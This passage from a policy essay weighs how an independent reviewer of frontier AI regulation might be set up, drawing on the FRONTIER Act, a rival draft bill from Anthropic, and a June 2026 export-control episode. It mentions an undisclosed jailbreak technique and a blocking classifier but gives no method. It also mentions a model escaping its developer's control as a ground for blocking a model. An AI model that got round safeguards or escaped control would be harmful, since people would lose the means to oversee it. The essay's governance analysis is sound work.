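Britain would face a harder problem because Anthropic is subject to American law. The June order applied to any foreign national anywhere, which includes a British reviewer and presumably most of AISI's testers. Even if Parliament had granted a right of access, Anthropic could not have let the reviewer try either model without breaking the order. The reviewer could have read what AISI learned before the launch and asked how British ministers responded when British customers lost the service, but could not have found out why they lost it.

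Parliament could require developers above a certain size to keep the relevant documents in London as a condition of selling to the public sector. That would work for incident logs and test results, which the United States has less reason to control. For the other documents, Britain would need an agreement that the United States would recognise the reviewer's clearance, which is conceivable given the two countries' long history of sharing intelligence. The storage requirement might lead some developers to sell to Britain later or not at all. Under the agreement, the United States would probably limit what the reviewer could publish.

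State secrets and trade secrets overlap in a case like this one. Publishing the wording of a jailbreak is dangerous, embarrasses the company and helps its competitors, so officials and the developer can ask for the same passage to be removed for different reasons. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their transparency reports on five grounds. One is protecting "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term that could cover almost any safeguard, including one that does not work.

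A better rule would require anyone who wants a redaction to give a reason and an expiry date for it. Anthropic says its new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The case for keeping the technique secret was therefore weaker in July than in June, unless the technique also worked on other companies' models.

The reviewer could also publish how serious a jailbreak is without explaining how to do it. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. But a scale written by developers may be lenient, so the reviewer would have to do the scoring. Expiry dates would lead to more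 arguments and take more staff time, and the reviewer would occasionally release something too early.

A lawyer working alone could not have rerun the June tests. The reviewer could borrow engineers from AISI, who have clearance and up-to-date skills. They would be a poor choice in a case like June's, though, because they would be judging their own colleagues' tests. Engineers on the reviewer's own staff would not have that conflict, but a small public office would struggle to match industry pay, and people who stop building or testing models soon fall behind.

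Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software on which astronauts' lives depend. An office with perhaps three or four engineers could keep the most important work, choosing the tests and interpreting the results, independent in the same way and hire outsiders to run the tests. The engineers' salaries would still cost far more than the British terrorism reviewer's single adviser, and a staff of four might include nobody who understood biological weapons.

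Finally, there are few court cases in which the reviewer's findings could help change the law. Judges and barristers did much to turn Anderson's reports on port powers into legal changes, but the June dispute ended in a negotiation. A statute could give developers a quick appeal against a stop order and allow the court to consider the reviewer's findings. Judges could then review excessive orders, but lenient decisions would still not reach them.

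Other routes are opening in the United States. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attempt by Florida to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the same team's *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists AI companies and the White House's ties to industry among the subjects lawmakers have promised to investigate. A committee with subpoena power could do a lot with a reviewer's report. But developers' staff will say less to a reviewer whose notes might end up in a lawsuit or a televised hearing.

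### One person or a panel

A single reviewer can publish as soon as the work is done, and readers know whose judgement it is. Anderson could fly to Washington, check a claim and report to Parliament without persuading any colleagues first. Members of a panel have to agree, which takes time and may soften the wording, and the American privacy board shows how easily a president can stop a panel from working.

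A panel can cover more subjects than a single reviewer, which is a serious advantage in a field that includes computer security, biology and administrative law. It may also be harder to capture. To use invented numbers, suppose each person a minister might appoint has a 30% chance of being captured. If the chances are independent, a panel of three has a captured majority only about 22% of the time. But if each person's chance is 60%, the panel's rises to about 65%, so a panel makes a bad appointment process slightly worse. In practice the chances would not be independent, since the same minister would choose all three members from the same small field.

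For frontier AI, one reviewer with a deputy and a few technical advisers seems the better choice, provided that the advisers can publish short dissents. This arrangement keeps most of the speed of a single reviewer and some of a panel's range of views. However, the reviewer still picks the advisers, who may be reluctant to disagree with the person who hired them.

### Part-time or full-time

Anderson argues that the reviewer should be part-time because somebody with another profession can risk annoying the government. Part-time work also attracts successful people who would not give up their careers for a public salary.

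The June episode is a strong counterargument. A reviewer who read the files one day a week, as Anderson did at the Home Office, would have had two or three days with them before the controls ended. The reviewer might also have been in court when the order arrived. Terrorism law produces emergencies too, but Parliament did not expect Anderson to report on each one within a month.

The other difficulty is the reviewer's outside work. A barrister's practice helps protect their independence, but an engineer's outside income would probably come from AI companies. A full-time reviewer, like Australia's current Monitor, therefore seems right for AI, with a long, non-renewable term to address the problems behind the dismissals and vacancies elsewhere. A full-time post would cost more and lose some of the best candidates. A recently retired judge might suit the job because they would have no career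 left to protect, and they could rely on the office's engineers for the technical work.

### Appointment by a minister or by Parliament

Ministers are more likely to trust a reviewer with secrets if they chose the reviewer themselves. Home Secretaries gave Anderson access to their files partly because they had appointed him. Ministers can also usually act faster than a legislature. In June the reviewer would have needed officials to hand over intelligence within days.

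But the minister is also under review. A minister who hopes to attract a developer's investment has a reason to choose a lenient reviewer, and the public may assume this has happened even when it hasn't. Parliament could appoint the reviewer instead, as it does the head of the National Audit Office. That would be slower, and MPs might prefer someone who shared their views on AI over someone who could read a file carefully.

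Britain already has a reasonable compromise in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. The Chancellor nominates its leaders, but the Commons Treasury Committee must consent to each appointment and any dismissal. For an AI reviewer, a joint committee of both Houses could have the same veto. Ministers would still choose the candidates, so the veto would block bad appointments more reliably than it would secure excellent ones.

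### A regulator that can stop releases

*Who Can Say No?* provides the strongest objection to having a reviewer, though it was not written for that purpose. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping it still makes a difference. Warning, auditing and publishing do not qualify. By that definition, an independent reviewer has no control, and a country that appointed one instead of a regulator would have nobody able to stop a dangerous release.

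That objection is correct. A reviewer cannot replace a regulator with power over releases. If Parliament had time to create only one, it should create the regulator.

A regulator still needs somebody to check it, because it can use its powers too freely or too little. Officials may have used a strong power too freely in June 2026. The Swiss financial regulator did the opposite with Credit Suisse. It had broad powers and had been worried about the bank for years, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A reviewer reading the regulator's files a year or two earlier might have asked publicly why it had not acted. That question could also have started a run on the bank, a danger that a reviewer of AI law would not face in the same form.

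### Licensed auditors and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a complete system. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put heavier duties on bigger developers. Rep. Trahan's office says a "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would need an annual compliance audit. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation.

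These verifiers would have access to unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. If a verifier decided that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model.

A provisional order under the Act would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a fresh finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Anthropic might well have fixed the Amazon jailbreak without a shutdown, since it trained the new classifier within the 18 days. But a provisional order could have lasted longer than the June controls.

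Under the Act, federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. "Diversion risk" is a different ground, so a government that found the new procedure inconvenient might keep using export controls. A reviewer could tell Congress if that happened.

A reviewer would check the verifiers, and would duplicate their work only if it tested models itself. Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, roughly the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The Government Accountability Office would already do part of a reviewer's job by reporting to Congress every year on the verifiers' independence from the industry. Congress would also receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how officials used the emergency power.

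Nobody outside the Commerce Department would be responsible for reviewing its decisions not to issue orders. If a verifier warned of a catastrophe and the Secretary did nothing, Congress might never hear about it. The thresholds would also need review, because the summary says that officials could raise them by rule but does not mention a power to lower them. If a cheaper training method let a small company build a dangerous model, only Congress could bring that company under the Act, and somebody with access to test results would have to alert Congress to the need.

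The simplest way to create an independent reviewer in the United States would therefore be to expand the Act's section on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), requiring it to review the whole Act as well as the market for verifiers. The GAO already has the protection from dismissal that a new agency would lack, but its staff would have to learn the subject.

The bill has made little progress. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing AI systems during tests, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US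 Tech Policy Roundup*, which on 2 November still described the FRONTIER Act as proposed. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters will probably have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority in both chambers.

The FRONTIER Act may face a rival bill, which Anthropic circulated in draft in October. Under the draft, registered evaluators would assess frontier models, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The court could block it only if it created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. AI safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would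 reconsider the risk thresholds, Lau and colleagues report.

Anthropic's draft would suit a reviewer better in one respect, because every attempt to block a model would lead to a court case, but it would also make such attempts rarer. Both bills would override at least some state laws, including California's SB 53. If a state created its own reviewer, federal law could therefore remove most of what that reviewer would have reviewed.

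### A body that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation funded largely by its members' fees, regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine brokers or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises the Authority. A similar body for AI could hire engineers at market rates without waiting for a government budget, and its staff would probably understand the technology better than most civil servants.

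In an older example, New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house before the Federal Reserve existed. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house inspected it and published the results, and it could suspend or expel a bank that did badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this to argue that supervision can begin as a contract and become law later. The banks had a strong motive, since one failure could start a panic that ruined the others. AI developers share some of that interest, because a disaster at one of them would bring stricter rules for all. But a developer can also gain when a competitor gets into trouble, and expelling a company from a voluntary association would not stop it from training models.

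The main danger, as in Stigler's account, is that the largest developers would pay most of the fees and could press for rules that keep newcomers out. A common fund would at least prevent each company from choosing its own examiner.

The reviewer would check both this body and the agency that supervised it. Congress already requires a similar review for stockbrokers. Every three years, the Government Accountability Office must review the Commission's oversight of the brokers' regulator. The industry should not help fund the reviewer, because both layers of oversight would then depend on the same companies.

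### The foundation in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues make the much smaller proposal that AI developers, investors and governments publicly answer three questions. Who inside the organisation can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

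An independent foundation would then judge the answers and reject general assurances such as "We take safety very seriously." To pass, an answer would need a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. If nobody has, the answer could still pass by saying so.

The foundation would have five to seven named members and would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers. Each organisation would see its judgement in advance and could publish a reply next to it. The members would serve for three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. This would protect them from an angry minister or developer, but it would do little to help if the members became too comfortable with one another.

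Developers and large investors would fund the foundation, each providing no more than 20% of the money, so it would need at least five contributors. If only the six companies that signed the White House accord were interested, two refusals would leave too few. The foundation would close if no developer or fund had taken part after two years. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

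Rosenbacke and colleagues' main precedent is Lagrådet, Sweden's Council on Legislation. Before the Swedish parliament votes on a bill, senior judges say publicly whether it is legally sound. They cannot block the bill, but the public can see when a government goes ahead despite their objections. A reviewer would closely resemble Lagrådet in its powers and publicity, but less so in its timing, since Lagrådet examines a law before anyone has used it and a reviewer examines what happened afterwards. The comparison is also only an illustration, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say that their historical examples are not evidence that an arrangement would work for AI.

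The foundation would not have security clearance or a right to see anyone's files. In June it could have written to the Commerce Department to ask who decided to restrict Fable 5 and what would have changed that person's mind, but the department could have ignored the letter. The foundation might get more answers from developers. If a company named the executive who could halt a release, the foundation would record the name, and a reviewer could read the company's messages to find out whether anyone had ever overruled that executive.

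A reviewer would check the answers that the foundation collected, with a little duplication where both asked developers the same things. The foundation needs no statute, so it could begin as soon as somebody funded it. This is an advantage in Britain, where there is no frontier AI law to review. Once a reviewer existed, the foundation could put its second question to the reviewer's office as well.
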